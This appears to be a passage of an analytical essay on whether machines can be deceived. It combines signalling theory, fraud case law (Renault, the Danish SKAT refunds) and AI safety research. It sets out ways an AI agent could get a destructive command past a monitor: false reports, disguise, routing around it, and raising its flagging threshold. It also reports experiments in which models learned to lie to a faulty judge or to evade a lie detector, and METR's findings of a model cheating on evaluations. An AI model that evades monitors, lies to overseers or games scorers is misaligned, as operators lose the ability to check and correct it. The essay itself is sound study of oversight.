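Suppose an agent does nothing harmful on most days, and the monitor allows everything it does. On the day the agent erases the database, the monitor again allows everything. To claim that the agent changed the monitor's behaviour, we need a baseline to compare the actual verdict with. The monitor's past behaviour can't be that baseline, because it is the same. Artiga and Paternotte similarly object to definitions that appeal to the receiver's behaviour, because successful deception may not change it.

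One alternative baseline is what the receiver would do without any signal. Birch describes a theory of signal content by Nicholas Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in which the baseline is whatever action has the best expected payoff when the receiver ignores all signals. For a monitor, the baseline depends on what its errors cost. Suppose that 5% of commands are harmful, that a harmful command costs a company $1,000 if it runs, and that blocking a harmless one costs $100. Allowing everything then costs an average of $50 per command and blocking everything costs $95, so the baseline is "allow". If a harmful command costs another company $10,000, allowing everything costs $500 per command, and the baseline is "block". If an agent used the same words at both companies and the monitor's verdict was "allow" each time, the agent would have changed the monitor's behaviour only at the second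 company.

Another baseline is the receiver's best response to the actual state. Artiga and Paternotte use it in their formal statement of Skyrms's conditions, which compares what each side gets with what it would have got from that response. For the erased database, the best response was "flag", so the monitor's "allow" counts as a change. But "allow" would also count as a change for a monitor so crude that it would have allowed the command under any description, even though the agent's description did not affect its verdict.

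For monitors, it is better to keep the command the same and change only what the agent did to influence the verdict. The operator can resubmit the command with a plain description. Suppose a monitor with a flagging threshold of 0.5 gives "routine cleanup" a score of 0.04 and "deletes the customer database" a score of 0.71. The verdict changes from "allow" to "flag", so the agent's wording caused the monitor to allow the command. If the plain description gets 0.12 instead, the agent's wording lowered the score but was unnecessary, because the monitor would have allowed the command anyway. The survey recommends something similar, noting that controlled interventions can measure a signal's effect on the receiver.

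This baseline also needs a specific alternative to compare with the agent's actual description. The same command might score 0.45 with no description, 0.71 with a neutral one and 0.98 with a confession of harmful intent. If the actual description scores below a threshold of 0.5, it changes the verdict compared with the neutral description or the confession, but not compared with no description. A neutral, accurate description seems the fairest choice, because an agent that says nothing may be withholding information, and few honest agents would have a harmful purpose to confess.

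### Jamming, bribery and switching off

Even with a good baseline, a change in behaviour isn't enough for deception. Someone can overload a monitor, switch it off, or bribe the person who reviews its flags, and each of these may let a harmful command through. A response-based definition needs a clause that excludes such cases.

The first clause of Searcy and Nowicki's definition excludes switching a monitor off, because a monitor without power registers nothing and gives no response. Cutting its data feed can be deception once Kenton and colleagues' addition about withheld signals is included. If the monitor is still running, it may register an empty log and report that nothing has happened, which would be appropriate if an empty log meant that the agent was idle.

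An overloaded monitor registers something but fails to answer in time. The clause about appropriateness ought to exclude this, since a timeout isn't a sensible response to anything the flood of input might mean. But some pipelines treat a timeout as an "allow", which would be appropriate if the flood meant that all was well, and the poachers example shows that the clause allows any meaning we supply. Birch's condition is stricter, and it isn't met if an engineer chose the rule because she thought delays were worse than missed commands. The pipeline then lets commands through because of her choice, not because timeouts used to go with harmless commands, so the attacker isn't exploiting anything the monitor learned.

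A bribed reviewer knows what the command does when he approves it. If the money is real, his response doesn't depend on anything false, so the third clause excludes the bribe. A briber who never means to pay deceives him about the money, but not about the command. Kenton and colleagues define manipulation separately. Their definition still requires that the human registers something and responds in a way that benefits the agent, but it replaces the other requirements with the requirement that the response results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state, or pressure from a penalty for refusing. Threats fit this definition better than bribes do, and they acknowledge that the definition may be too broad.

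Tampering with the target's internal workings is harder to exclude. Some *Microphallus* parasites make the small crustaceans they live in swim at the surface of the water instead of the bottom, which helps the parasites reach their next host. In their 2018 paper, Artiga and Paternotte conceded that a full theory of deception might have to take such cases into account. Their later requirement of a partial copy excludes the parasite, which copies nothing, and would also exclude someone who edits a classifier's weights. But it also excludes disruptive coloration, which many people would probably call deceptive. These markings break up an animal's outline so that predators can't make out its shape.

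Writers also disagree about whether interfering with a target's reasoning can count as deception. In *Manipulation, deception, the victim's reasoning and her evidence* (2024), Krstić rejects an argument that compromising a victim's reasoning is manipulative but not deceptive.

Locks pose a different problem, because on Searcy and Nowicki's definition a burglar who uses a copied key has deceived the lock. The lock registers the key's shape and opens, which benefits the burglar and would be appropriate if that shape meant that the owner was at the door. Similarly, someone who uses a metal slug has deceived the vending machine. Birch's definition excludes both cases because neither device acquired its response through learning or natural selection. It also excludes a keyword filter whose list an engineer wrote by hand, but it does not exclude a filter with the same list if a program learned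 that list from examples.

One could treat the two filters alike by counting design as well as learning, as Artiga and Paternotte do when they say that a screwdriver has a function because somebody intended it to have one. The lock then becomes a possible target again. It may be better to accept this and treat "deceive" as a technical term when the target is a device, much as some legislators have defined offences by how a machine responds, without asking what it believes.

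## How the law treats lies told to machines

Courts and legislators have had to deal with people who obtain money, cars and train tickets by lying to machines. English law started from the view that deception acts on a mind. In *Re London and Globe Finance* (1903), Mr Justice Buckley said that to deceive is to induce a state of mind by falsehood, and that to defraud is to induce a course of action by deceit. Someone who feeds a metal slug to a vending machine induces a course of action, but on Buckley's view he does so by deceit only if the machine has a state of mind.

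According to a digest of *Davies v Flackett* (1973), nobody can deceive a machine because it has no mind, although the answer might differ under the Theft Acts, which then contained the main deception offences. *Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission for England and Wales, applies the same reasoning to those Acts. A machine can't believe that a proposition is true or false, so a person who gave it false information committed no deception offence. If he obtained goods from the machine, he had usually committed theft. But someone who used another person's card details to pay for internet access might have committed no offence, because access is a service and not property.

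Prosecutors could avoid the problem if they could show that a person had been deceived. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), a man awaiting extradition to Germany argued that the evidence didn't show an offence under English law. The judges held that the alleged scheme had deceived people and not just a machine, which was enough for the offence of obtaining a money transfer by deception.

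The campaign group Liberty told the Law Commission that such cases nearly always involve a deceived human being. The Commission thought this was no longer true. A man might buy a train ticket from a machine with a forged card and then show the ticket to an inspector. The inspector cares whether passengers have tickets, not how they got them, so the man hasn't deceived him either.

### Shop assistants who never thought about it

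The belief requirement also caused trouble when the target was a person. Banks guaranteed payments by certain cards, so a shop that followed the rules got its money even if the card was stolen or the customer had exceeded her limit. Shop assistants so had little reason to wonder whether a customer was allowed to use her card. The defendants in *Charles* and *Lambie* argued that even if they had made a false pretence, they had deceived nobody.

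The House of Lords rejected the argument. It held that a customer who presents a card normally implies that she has authority to use it, and that she obtains the goods by deception if she lacks that authority and the merchant would have refused the card had he known.

The Law Commission noted that many lawyers found this reasoning artificial and that it could fail at trial. A shop assistant might admit that she would have taken the card anyway because the bank was going to pay, and the jury would then have to acquit. Similarly, a monitor that gives the same verdict either way accepts nothing under Ward and colleagues' test for acceptance.

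### Three ways to include machines

One solution was to widen the meaning of "deception" to include lies told to machines. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 had already done something similar for false documents, by treating a machine's response to a forgery as equivalent to a person's acceptance of it. In 2000 the Law Commission proposed a general deception offence that would cover machines too, but after reading the replies to its proposal, it accepted that this was too artificial and would create difficulties in ordinary cases with human victims.

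The Commission decided that deception wasn't what made such conduct wrong. Someone who puts a foreign coin into a vending machine and someone who opens it with a screwdriver both steal the contents. The Commission thought it would be absurd to treat them differently just because the first had "misrepresented" something to the machine. Similarly, it hardly matters whether someone gets into a subscription website with another person's password or by bypassing the password screen. The Commission therefore recommended an offence of obtaining services dishonestly that did not require deception.

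Parliament removed any requirement about the target's state of mind from the offence of fraud by false representation. Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, a person may make a representation by submitting it to a system or device that can receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. They also explain that the wording is general because it would be artificial to treat software differently from a postal system, where a false statement may also never reach a person.

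English fraud by false representation still requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. But the gain or loss needn't occur, and it doesn't matter whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived. The offence is therefore more like lying than deceiving. A person can commit it even if the machine rejects the number he enters, just as he can lie to someone who doesn't believe him. The Act makes it easier to convict people who lie to machines, but it doesn't settle whether machines can be deceived.

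Australian legislators kept the word "deception" but changed its meaning. Section 133.1 of the federal Criminal Code and section 192B of the Crimes Act of New South Wales both define deception to include conduct that causes a computer, machine or electronic device to make a response that the person isn't authorised to cause. This definition is based on the machine's response, judged against what the person has permission to make the machine do.

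By that standard, an agent that got a destructive command past a monitor would deceive it if the agent wasn't authorized to make the monitor allow that command. The agent's description of the command wouldn't have to be false or even affect the verdict. The definition is therefore too broad, like other response-based definitions, and could cover an attack that merely overloaded the monitor. It also makes deception depend on whoever grants the authority, so two agents could send identical messages to identical monitors and only the one without permission would deceive its monitor.

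Germany created a separate offence of computer fraud in section 263a of its Criminal Code because ordinary fraud there requires a person to be mistaken. The offence covers damaging someone's property by influencing the result of data processing in several ways, including using incorrect data and the unauthorised use of data. Read literally, "unauthorised" could cover almost any breach of a contract about how to use a computer. Courts and commentators therefore often ask whether the same act would have deceived a person in the machine's place.

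Under the human-substitute test, an act against a machine is computer fraud if it would have deceived a person in the machine's place. The test doesn't require the machine to have beliefs. A thief who uses a stolen card and its PIN at a cash machine commits computer fraud, because a bank clerk would have taken him for the account holder. If he instead opens the machine with a screwdriver, he doesn't commit computer fraud, because he makes no claim that a clerk could believe.

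The difficulty is deciding what the imaginary person knows and checks. A cashier who looked at a metal slug would see that it wasn't a coin, but one who could only weigh and measure it might be deceived. An account holder who withdraws money he can't repay might deceive a clerk who was supposed to consider his finances, but not one who checked only the card, the PIN and the withdrawal limit.

The choice of imaginary person matters for monitors too. Suppose an agent describes a command as "routine cleanup" when it erases the customer database. A person who saw only the description might believe it, while an engineer who read the whole command would notice the deletion. If the imaginary person is the engineer, the agent deceives nobody, even though the description got the command past the classifier. If the person can use only the features that the classifier uses, he is so much like the classifier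 that working out what he would believe is hardly easier than working out what the classifier would believe.

### Reliance by a system

In a civil claim for deceit, the claimant must show that a false statement induced it to act. In 2007, an English court had to decide whether a company could meet this requirement when a computer had acted on the statement, as Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports.

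Renault UK offered discounts to members of a pilots' association and their immediate families. Fleetpro placed 217 orders under the scheme in ten months, but only three were for eligible buyers. Its sole director emailed the orders to a Renault sales executive with a code that marked them as pilots' orders. The executive printed the emails, and his assistant typed them into Renault UK's computer, which ordered the cars and recorded the discount.

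Judge Richard Seymour accepted in principle that a fraudulent misrepresentation could be made to a machine "acting on behalf of the claimant", provided somebody had set up the machine not to process the transaction if given the correct information. Fleetpro met this condition when the pilots' code went into the computer. But Seymour described the misrepresentation as made to Renault UK. The computer received it for the company, much as an employee might.

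The case is unusual because some of Renault's employees may have known that the statements made to its computer were false. Seymour found that two of them either understood how Fleetpro was making the sales or closed their eyes to what was obvious. A comparable scheme for Microsoft had produced five sales in three years. He nevertheless followed a 1914 ruling that someone accused of deceit can't defend himself by saying that the victim's agent knew the truth. Renault UK therefore proved that it had relied on the false statements, but it lost the case because it had made a profit on every car.

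The Commercial Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025) explains how a system could rely on a statement. Suppose an online form has a box that applicants tick to declare that they are eligible, and the program rejects any form that leaves it blank. Mr Justice Andrew Baker thought that an applicant who falsely ticks the box can induce the program's acceptance, even though no human considers the application. The system's designers required a tick because they took it to be a declaration of eligibility. They relied on such declarations in advance, and their reliance is completed each time the program processes a form.

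Baker applied the same reasoning to clerks. If a clerk only has to check that the box is ticked, it doesn't matter whether he thinks about what the tick means. He could even misunderstand it completely, as long as that didn't affect what he did. The contrast between a person and a device motivated the belief requirement, but much of that contrast disappears here because the clerk's mind plays no more part in the decision than the program does.

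Baker's concept of systemic reliance also covers a case that the traditional definition handles badly. When a monitor's verdict triggers an action and nobody reads the log, the operator may never form a belief about the harmful command. On Baker's account, she could still have relied on the agent's statement by building a pipeline that acts on such statements. But her reliance consists of a general expectation, which may well be true. If 999 applicants in 1,000 tick the box honestly, a designer who expects most declarations to be true isn't mistaken, even about the group that includes the liar.

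### Why the Danish tax authority was not misled

Baker accepted systemic reliance in principle but didn't find it in the case before him, which concerned refunds of Danish dividend tax. Danish companies withheld 27% of each dividend as tax, and some foreign investors, such as American pension funds, could reclaim it under tax treaties. Between mid-2012 and mid-2015, Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 invalid refund claims worth almost 12.1 billion Danish kroner, or about £1.4 billion.

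The claims came from share sales agreed on or before the day a company declared its dividend, but completed after the date that determined who would receive the dividend. In March 2015, for example, the company Ellbell agreed to buy 538,827 Carlsberg shares from a seller that didn't own them. Ellbell then agreed to lend the same number back to the seller through two other companies. A financial firm recorded a payment to Ellbell that referred to Carlsberg's dividend, with an amount for "tax". SKAT accepted that record as support for a refund claim and paid the claim in full.

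SKAT argued that each claim implied the investor had owned the shares, received a dividend and borne the tax. English courts presume that a fraudulent statement had its intended effect if it was likely to do so, and this presumption is hard to rebut. Baker held that the evidence clearly rebutted it.

One clerk, Sven Nielsen, did most of the work, and by 2015 he was processing 70 to 80 claims a day. He checked that the figures were consistent, the investor had the right tax status and the paperwork was complete. The judge rejected SKAT's portrayal of him as someone who had considered the documents' statements about ownership and tax. The judge found that this had never been part of his job, and that his beliefs about shareholders and dividends had no effect on which claims he approved.

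The remaining question was whether the system had relied on the statements, which Nielsen's lack of thought didn't rule out. SKAT called no witness who could explain why the refund procedure had its particular requirements, and asked the court to infer that the procedure's designers had meant to obtain the statements SKAT alleged. The documents suggested otherwise. In 2006 a French company had claimed more than half of all the tax withheld on a telephone company's dividend, although another investor apparently owned 88.2% of the shares. Senior officials discussed the problem and recognised that they couldn't tell from their usual paperwork who was entitled to a refund. SKAT later simplified the form, dropping a requirement that the Danish company certify that it had withheld the tax.

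In 2012 an official wrote that he didn't dare put a figure on the losses from unjustified refunds. By 2015 the refunds in this case alone equalled 75% of the total tax on Carlsberg's dividend. Baker thought this could not have happened if SKAT's process had checked for ownership or entitlement before paying. He also found that SKAT would have paid even if the paperwork had openly described the money as compensation in place of a dividend.

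Baker concluded that SKAT knew it wasn't receiving the statements it later alleged, and paid anyway. Its controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent". Sanjay Shah, who devised the largest of the schemes, had compared the situation to a street sign saying "please help yourself". Baker found Shah dishonest in several ways and rejected his evidence that he had thought the claims were valid. But he found that Shah hadn't thought the scheme involved telling SKAT anything false.

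The lax controls mattered as evidence of what had caused the payments. The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) explains that a defendant can't escape a fraud claim by showing that the victim should have spotted the fraud. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a law firm's commentary, therefore goes too far when it warns that an inadequate automated system will defeat a claim. A system with poor controls can still depend on the information people give it. The program with the tick-box doesn't check whether applicants are eligible, but a false tick can still mislead the company that uses the program.

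SKAT got permission to appeal in January 2026, and according to Dechert the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in March 2027. The court could disagree about what the claims stated, or about whether SKAT relied on those statements, without rejecting the idea that a system can rely on something.

### Misled or merely exploited

Whether an agent misleads a system or exploits it depends on whether the designers made the system act on a statement because they trusted that statement to be true. For example, two monitors might each let an agent delete a customer database. The first blocks any deletion unless the agent writes "the user authorised this", because the operator trusts agents to write it only when it is true. An agent that writes it falsely misleads the operator through the monitor. The second monitor allows every deletion from a particular folder, whatever the agent writes. An agent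 that moves the database into that folder and deletes it has exploited a gap, and falsely claiming authorisation would not have affected the result.

On this view the first monitor can be as simple as a program that searches for one phrase, and nobody would have to credit it with a thin belief. If the operator of the second monitor knew about the gap and left it open, she would be in much the same position as SKAT. She might have a good complaint about the lost database, but she couldn't truthfully say that the monitor allowed the deletion because of a lie about authorisation.

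Trained classifiers are harder to fit into Baker's account because they learn from examples, and nobody may have decided that "routine cleanup" should count in a command's favour. The operator can show that the phrase lowered the score, but under Baker's account it also matters why the designers made the system respond as it does. The designers might say that they expected agents to describe their commands honestly. SKAT tried a similar argument about trusting taxpayers to do the right thing, and Baker held that such general trust couldn't replace reliance on the particular statements SKAT had alleged.

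The Dechert commentary raises a related worry about systems whose workings nobody can observe or test, since a company may be unable to show how such a system relied on anything. Systemic reliance therefore fits hand-written rules better than learned ones, whereas Birch's definition of deception covers learned responses and excludes hand-written rules. Developers can often explain why a phrase lowers the score only by pointing to the training data, which is enough to meet Birch's definition but might not satisfy a judge.

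The judgment also uses a different baseline from the card cases. SKAT argued that Nielsen would have rejected the claims if somebody had told him the truth. Baker said the proper comparison was with what would have happened if nobody had made the alleged statements. These comparisons can give different answers. A doorman might let in anyone who walks past quietly but stop a man who admitted he was a burglar. If a burglar claims to be an electrician, the claim doesn't influence the doorman, who would have let him in without it. The claim would look more important than it was if we asked, as the House of Lords did about the merchant, what the doorman would have done had he known the truth.

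### Whether liability settles anything

Someone who thinks that only believers can be deceived may reply that none of this law is about what deception is. Legislators want to stop people from taking things without paying, and they define words to suit that purpose. A statute could define "vehicle" to include horses so that parking fines applied to riders, but horses still wouldn't be vehicles. The Australian definitions are similar, and the British Parliament solved the problem without needing the word "deception".

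The two civil cases support this reply, because whether a claimant wins doesn't show whether it was deceived. Renault UK proved that it had relied on false statements and recovered nothing. SKAT failed to prove that anyone had misled it, but the Commercial Court still assessed about 2.45 billion kroner as due from Syntax, a company that hadn't responded to the claim in time. Baker noted that Syntax would have had a good defence. Danish courts convicted some of the people involved, and a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against several parties, but neither result was relevant in London, where the judge had to decide SKAT's particular claims on the evidence it presented there.

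The Law Commission thought it absurd to distinguish the foreign coin from the screwdriver when assigning guilt, but that distinction could be the most useful one for preventing the next theft. If two people deserve the same punishment, the law has a reason to ignore how they got the chocolate bar. A designer who wants to protect the machine has no such reason, since a better coin sensor will stop the foreign coin and a stronger lock will stop the screwdriver.

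The reasoning about reliance is harder to dismiss as policy. Whether a statement affected a payment, and why the system required that statement, are facts that would be the same if no money were at stake. They can show that a false statement worked through a system as its designers expected true statements to, but not that the system itself was the victim. Seymour treated the computer as acting for Renault UK, and Baker traced a system's reliance back to the people who designed it. English civil law therefore gives more support to the view that one can deceive a company through its machine than to the view that one can deceive the machine.

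## Evading monitors and gaming reward models

English courts look for a false statement that a system relied on, but an AI agent can get a destructive command past a monitor without stating anything at all. Someone who says that an agent "evaded" its monitor may mean any of four acts:

1. False report: the agent tells the monitor something untrue, for example that the user authorised the deletion of the customer database.
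2. Disguise: the agent says nothing untrue but makes the deletion look like ordinary maintenance.
3. Avoidance: the agent deletes the database from a machine whose commands the monitor doesn't receive.
4. Tampering: the agent changes the monitor itself, for example by raising the threshold above which it flags a command.

A burglar could get past a guard by claiming he is there to fix the boiler, by wearing overalls and saying nothing, by entering on a side that nobody patrols, or by drugging the guard's coffee.

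The difference between a false report and a disguise matters in practice because some safeguards work only on statements. Anthropic points out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can hide a lot without asserting anything false.

The table shows whether each act is deception if the agent acted to get its command through and the monitor is a trained text classifier or a prompted language model. Ward and colleagues use acceptance as a behavioural substitute for belief. The response-based column uses Birch's definition, under which a deceiver exploits a response the target learned in other circumstances. The last column uses Mr Justice Baker's idea of reliance by a system, so a "yes" there means the agent misled the operator through the monitor.

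| Act | Belief requirement | Acceptance | Response-based definition | Legal reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Yes, if the monitor has beliefs | Yes, if the verdict depends on the fact reported | Yes, if the monitor learned to respond to such reports | Yes, if the designers made the monitor act on such reports |
| Disguise | Yes, if the monitor has beliefs | Yes, if the monitor would flag the act on seeing what it was | Yes, if an appearance counts as a signal | Only if the conduct implies a statement |
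| Avoidance | Usually no | Yes, if the monitor still gives a verdict | No, unless silence counts as a signal | No |
| Tampering | No, if a deceiver must work through evidence | Depends on how much of the monitor still works | No | No |

### Where the definitions disagree

The four approaches come closest to agreeing about false reports. They disagree about disguise, because the reliance approach requires a statement and the others don't. Someone in overalls can deceive a guard without saying anything. A court might still treat conduct as a statement, as the House of Lords did when it held that a customer who presents a card implies that she may use it. Similarly, an agent that submits its deletion through a channel reserved for routine maintenance could imply that the deletion is routine. If the agent merely times its deletion to coincide with many others, it is hard to say what it has implied,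 or to whom.

The disagreement is stranger when an agent avoids the monitor. Suppose a monitor returns a verdict of "normal" or "alert" every hour, based on the commands that have reached it. The agent deletes the database from a machine outside the monitor's view, and the next verdict is "normal". The monitor would have returned "normal" if it had observed that there was no deletion, and "alert" if it had observed the deletion. By the test for acceptance, it therefore accepts that there was no deletion, which is false. If the agent chose that machine to keep the verdict at "normal", it also meets Ward and colleagues' other conditions, so it has deceived the monitor under their definition.

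A monitor that runs only when a command arrives would have given no verdict, so it would have accepted nothing. I find it hard to believe that the same deletion deceives a monitor that runs on a schedule but not one that runs on demand. The agent's act did not change what either monitor received.

Acceptance also gives the odd result that raising a monitor's threshold slightly can count as deception, while raising it much further doesn't. Suppose the command to delete the database gets a score of 0.71, and would get 0.98 if the input also contained a sentence saying it was unauthorised. If the agent raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the monitor allows the command but would still flag it if the input included that sentence, so it falsely accepts that the command is authorised. If the agent instead raises the threshold so far that the monitor flags nothing, the verdict is "allow" with or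 without the sentence, so the monitor accepts nothing and hasn't been deceived.

The other approaches avoid this because they depend on how the wrong verdict came about. An agent that raises the threshold gives the monitor no misleading evidence, makes no statement for anyone to rely on and exploits nothing the monitor learned. It changes how the monitor responds, and that seems the right reason to keep tampering separate from deception.

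All four acts can still deceive an operator who relies on the verdicts, whatever they do to the monitor.

### How a score selects misleading answers

A reward model's score changes the model it evaluates, so misleading answers can become common even if that model never planned to mislead.

Suppose that a model gives a misleading answer to some question 10% of the time and an honest one 90% of the time, and that the reward model scores the misleading answer one point higher. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from where the model started, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

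$$\frac{p_{\text{misleading}}}{p_{\text{honest}}}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times e^{1/\beta}$$

After training with $\beta=1$, the model gives the misleading answer 23% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.25$, it does so 86% of the time. Training increases how often the model gives an answer it already gave occasionally. The calculation doesn't require the model to represent the reward model, predict its score or want anything.

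That makes it hard to name a deceiver. The developers didn't want misleading answers, and the model intended nothing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares a model that reproduces deceptive patterns from its prompt or training to a person reading out a misleading script. The reader may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. In reward-model training, nobody wrote the strategy, because selection by score produced it bit by bit. Definitions based on function can more easily name the model as the deceiver. It qualifies for the same reason as the firefly, because its habit exists due to the response it got.

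They also require something to have gone wrong in the target, and it isn't always clear that anything has. Suppose people compared pairs of answers and always preferred the correct one, which usually also sounded more confident. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score confidence highly, and so give a high score to a confident wrong answer. This fits Birch's definition well, because the reward model learned its response to confidence from cases in which the more confident answer was usually correct.

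If the people whose preferences trained the reward model preferred confident wrong answers, the model reproduces their mistake. Birch's definition then no longer applies, because training rewarded the model for giving such answers high scores in exactly this situation.

A reward model can also lack the information needed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If it scores answers about a story without being given the story, its score can't depend on which answer is correct. It accepts nothing about correctness, so by that test nobody can deceive it on that point, though a plausible argument may still raise its score.

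### A judge that was wrong about fruit

*Tall Tales at Different Scales* describes an early experiment, from the summer of 2023, that used an automated judge deliberately built with a systematic error. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, supervised by Ward, tuned language models to give answers that this judge would rate as true.

Each item in the data had a short passage, a question about it and an answer. The researchers tuned two judges from the same language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained one on correct labels. For the other, they reversed the label on every question about fruit, so that it would rate false answers about fruit as true and true ones as false.

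They then used the faulty judge to tune other models on about 2,600 examples. In one version, the model learned from answers the judge rated as true. In another, the reward was the judge's probability that an answer was true. The researchers used the accurate judge to measure truthfulness on a test set of about 2,800 examples, half of them about fruit.

The models learned to give false answers that exploited the judge's error. A version of GPT-3.5 received a passage saying that apples are round, but answered that they are square and repeated this when asked whether it was sure. To find out whether such models believed their answers, the researchers changed the passages. When the passage said that apples are low in potassium, the model answered that they have a lot. When the passage said that they have a lot, the model answered that they aren't a good source. The model had to use what the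 passage said to contradict it both times, so the researchers classed these answers as lies.

Hofstätter and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, and it was not always clear. The same model answered that bananas are green whether the passage called them yellow or green, so the test could not identify its belief. They also argued informally for the step from lying to deception, claiming that a model tuned to be rated as truthful intends to be rated as truthful. This is less convincing for the models that learned only from approved answers, since their own answers were never scored.

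The same test can be applied to the judge, which also sees the passage. If the judge learned the reversed labels as intended, it approves "square" when the passage says that apples are round, and would reject "square" if the passage said that they were square. It doesn't act as though it had observed that apples are square, so it doesn't accept that they are, and the model hasn't deceived it on Ward and colleagues' definition. The judge is also lying by the standard that the researchers applied to the answering models.

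It seems more sensible to say that the judge's "true" has come to mean "false" for claims about fruit, and that the models learned to use it that way. The judge also did what its developers wanted, because they intended these errors so that it could stand in for human evaluators who make systematic mistakes. The program needn't have false beliefs to do this, even though those evaluators would.

### Training with a lie detector

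More recent experiments use a probe as a lie detector when labelling a reward model's training data. Responses the probe flags go to a careful, expensive labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one who may believe a plausible lie. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that this could produce either mostly honest models or models that lied in over 85% of their responses, depending on the detector's accuracy and details of the training.

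Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the work with models of up to 405 billion parameters. Both labellers in the experiment were simulated. Each honest response had a value of 1, each lie that the detector missed had a value of 2, and each lie that it flagged had a value of −1. The probability that the labels favoured the honest response was

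$$P(\text{honest})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{honest}}}}{e^{R_{\text{honest}}}+e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}$$

where $R$ is the value of each response. A missed lie therefore beat the honest response about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and then used its scores to train another model.

When the detector used in labelling caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from the smallest trained model, which had 1 billion parameters, and 14% of responses from the largest. These rates count a lie as undetected if it scored below a fixed threshold of 0.999, so they can include lies that the detector would have flagged during labelling. With less sensitive detectors, the rate fell less reliably as model size increased.

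The experiment contains many lies, but little in it could be deceived. In real life the cheap labeller might be a person with a false belief, but here it is a rule that assigns a 2. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how often a reward model scored a randomly chosen undetected lie above a randomly chosen honest response. Trained models generally told more undetected lies when this happened more often. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. But the labels favoured those lies too, so the larger reward models were learning their labels better. It would be perverse to call them easier to deceive because they predicted the preferences they were trained on more accurately.

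The detector did miss lies that it was supposed to catch, but it influenced the final model's training only indirectly. It affected the labels used to train the reward model, whose scores were then used to train the final model. Because the final model never received the detector's output, an intention to deceive the detector is an unlikely explanation if the model's lies get past it. Lying fell overall because larger models already lied less before the last stage of training, and this outweighed the effect of their reward models.

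These rates don't measure how often ordinary training produces models that lie, because every comparison paired a lie with an honest response and the simulated labeller always favoured undetected lies.

### A scorer that accepts a cheat

Testers also use automated scorers to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

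The estimate depended enormously on what METR did with the cheats:

| Treatment of detected cheats | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheats as failures, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the cheats out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

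Whether a model that cheats deceives the scorer depends on the cheat. Suppose the scorer checks only whether an answer is correct, and a model gets the correct answer in a way the task forbids. The verdict "correct" is true, and a full account of what the model did wouldn't have changed it. The scorer isn't deceived about whether the model followed the rules, because its verdict doesn't cover that. Similarly, a stopwatch records the right time for a marathon runner who takes a short cut, though the officials may wrongly believe that she ran the whole course.

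If a model exploits a bug to make the scorer pass work that doesn't function, the verdict is false, just as a vending machine's is when it accepts a fake coin. This is a better candidate for deception, but some bugs let a model change the scorer itself, and exploiting one of those is closer to tampering.

METR wasn't deceived by the cheats it detected. The scorer may have passed them, but the people who read the results recognized them as cheats. If METR missed any cheats, however, it counted them as honest successes even in the 11.3-hour estimate, which would then be too high.

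An answer correctly marked "correct" may still come from a forbidden strategy, so whether the scorer was deceived can't decide which figure to use. Someone who wants to know which tasks the model can do within the rules should count cheats as failures. The figure of over 270 hours is closer to a measure of what the scorer will accept. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

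### What research rubrics count

Researchers who count cases of deception need rules for what qualifies, and two sets of rules from 2026 concern mainly the deceiver. Shkolnikov warns against four mistakes:

1. Treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had made the choice earlier. Models told to choose one of ten options secretly gave answers spread across all ten when asked later, so there had been no particular choice to report.
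2. Treating a false output as the model's preference. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can give a false answer that it ranked below the true one.
3. Treating a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone.
4. Treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own when the prompt or the training data supplied it.

To test for the third mistake, he had two models play a trader who had used inside information and had to report to a manager. In some versions of the prompt, the manager already knew where the information came from. When she didn't, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other. These effects were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones.

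This test doesn't directly apply to a keyword filter, because a filter can't already know anything. An experimenter could instead vary whether the verdict can still change. An agent that disguises its command only when the disguise might affect the verdict is responding to the monitor, whether or not the monitor has beliefs. But an agent that tampers with a monitor only when tampering would help is also responding to the monitor. The adapted test would therefore show that the agent was trying to get a particular verdict, but not whether it was trying to deceive.

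Under Shkolnikov's definition, a system deceives only if its output misrepresents what it knows and it intends to mislead the recipient. This excludes avoidance, most tampering, and habits the system learned because a reward model scored them highly, if it had no intention to mislead.

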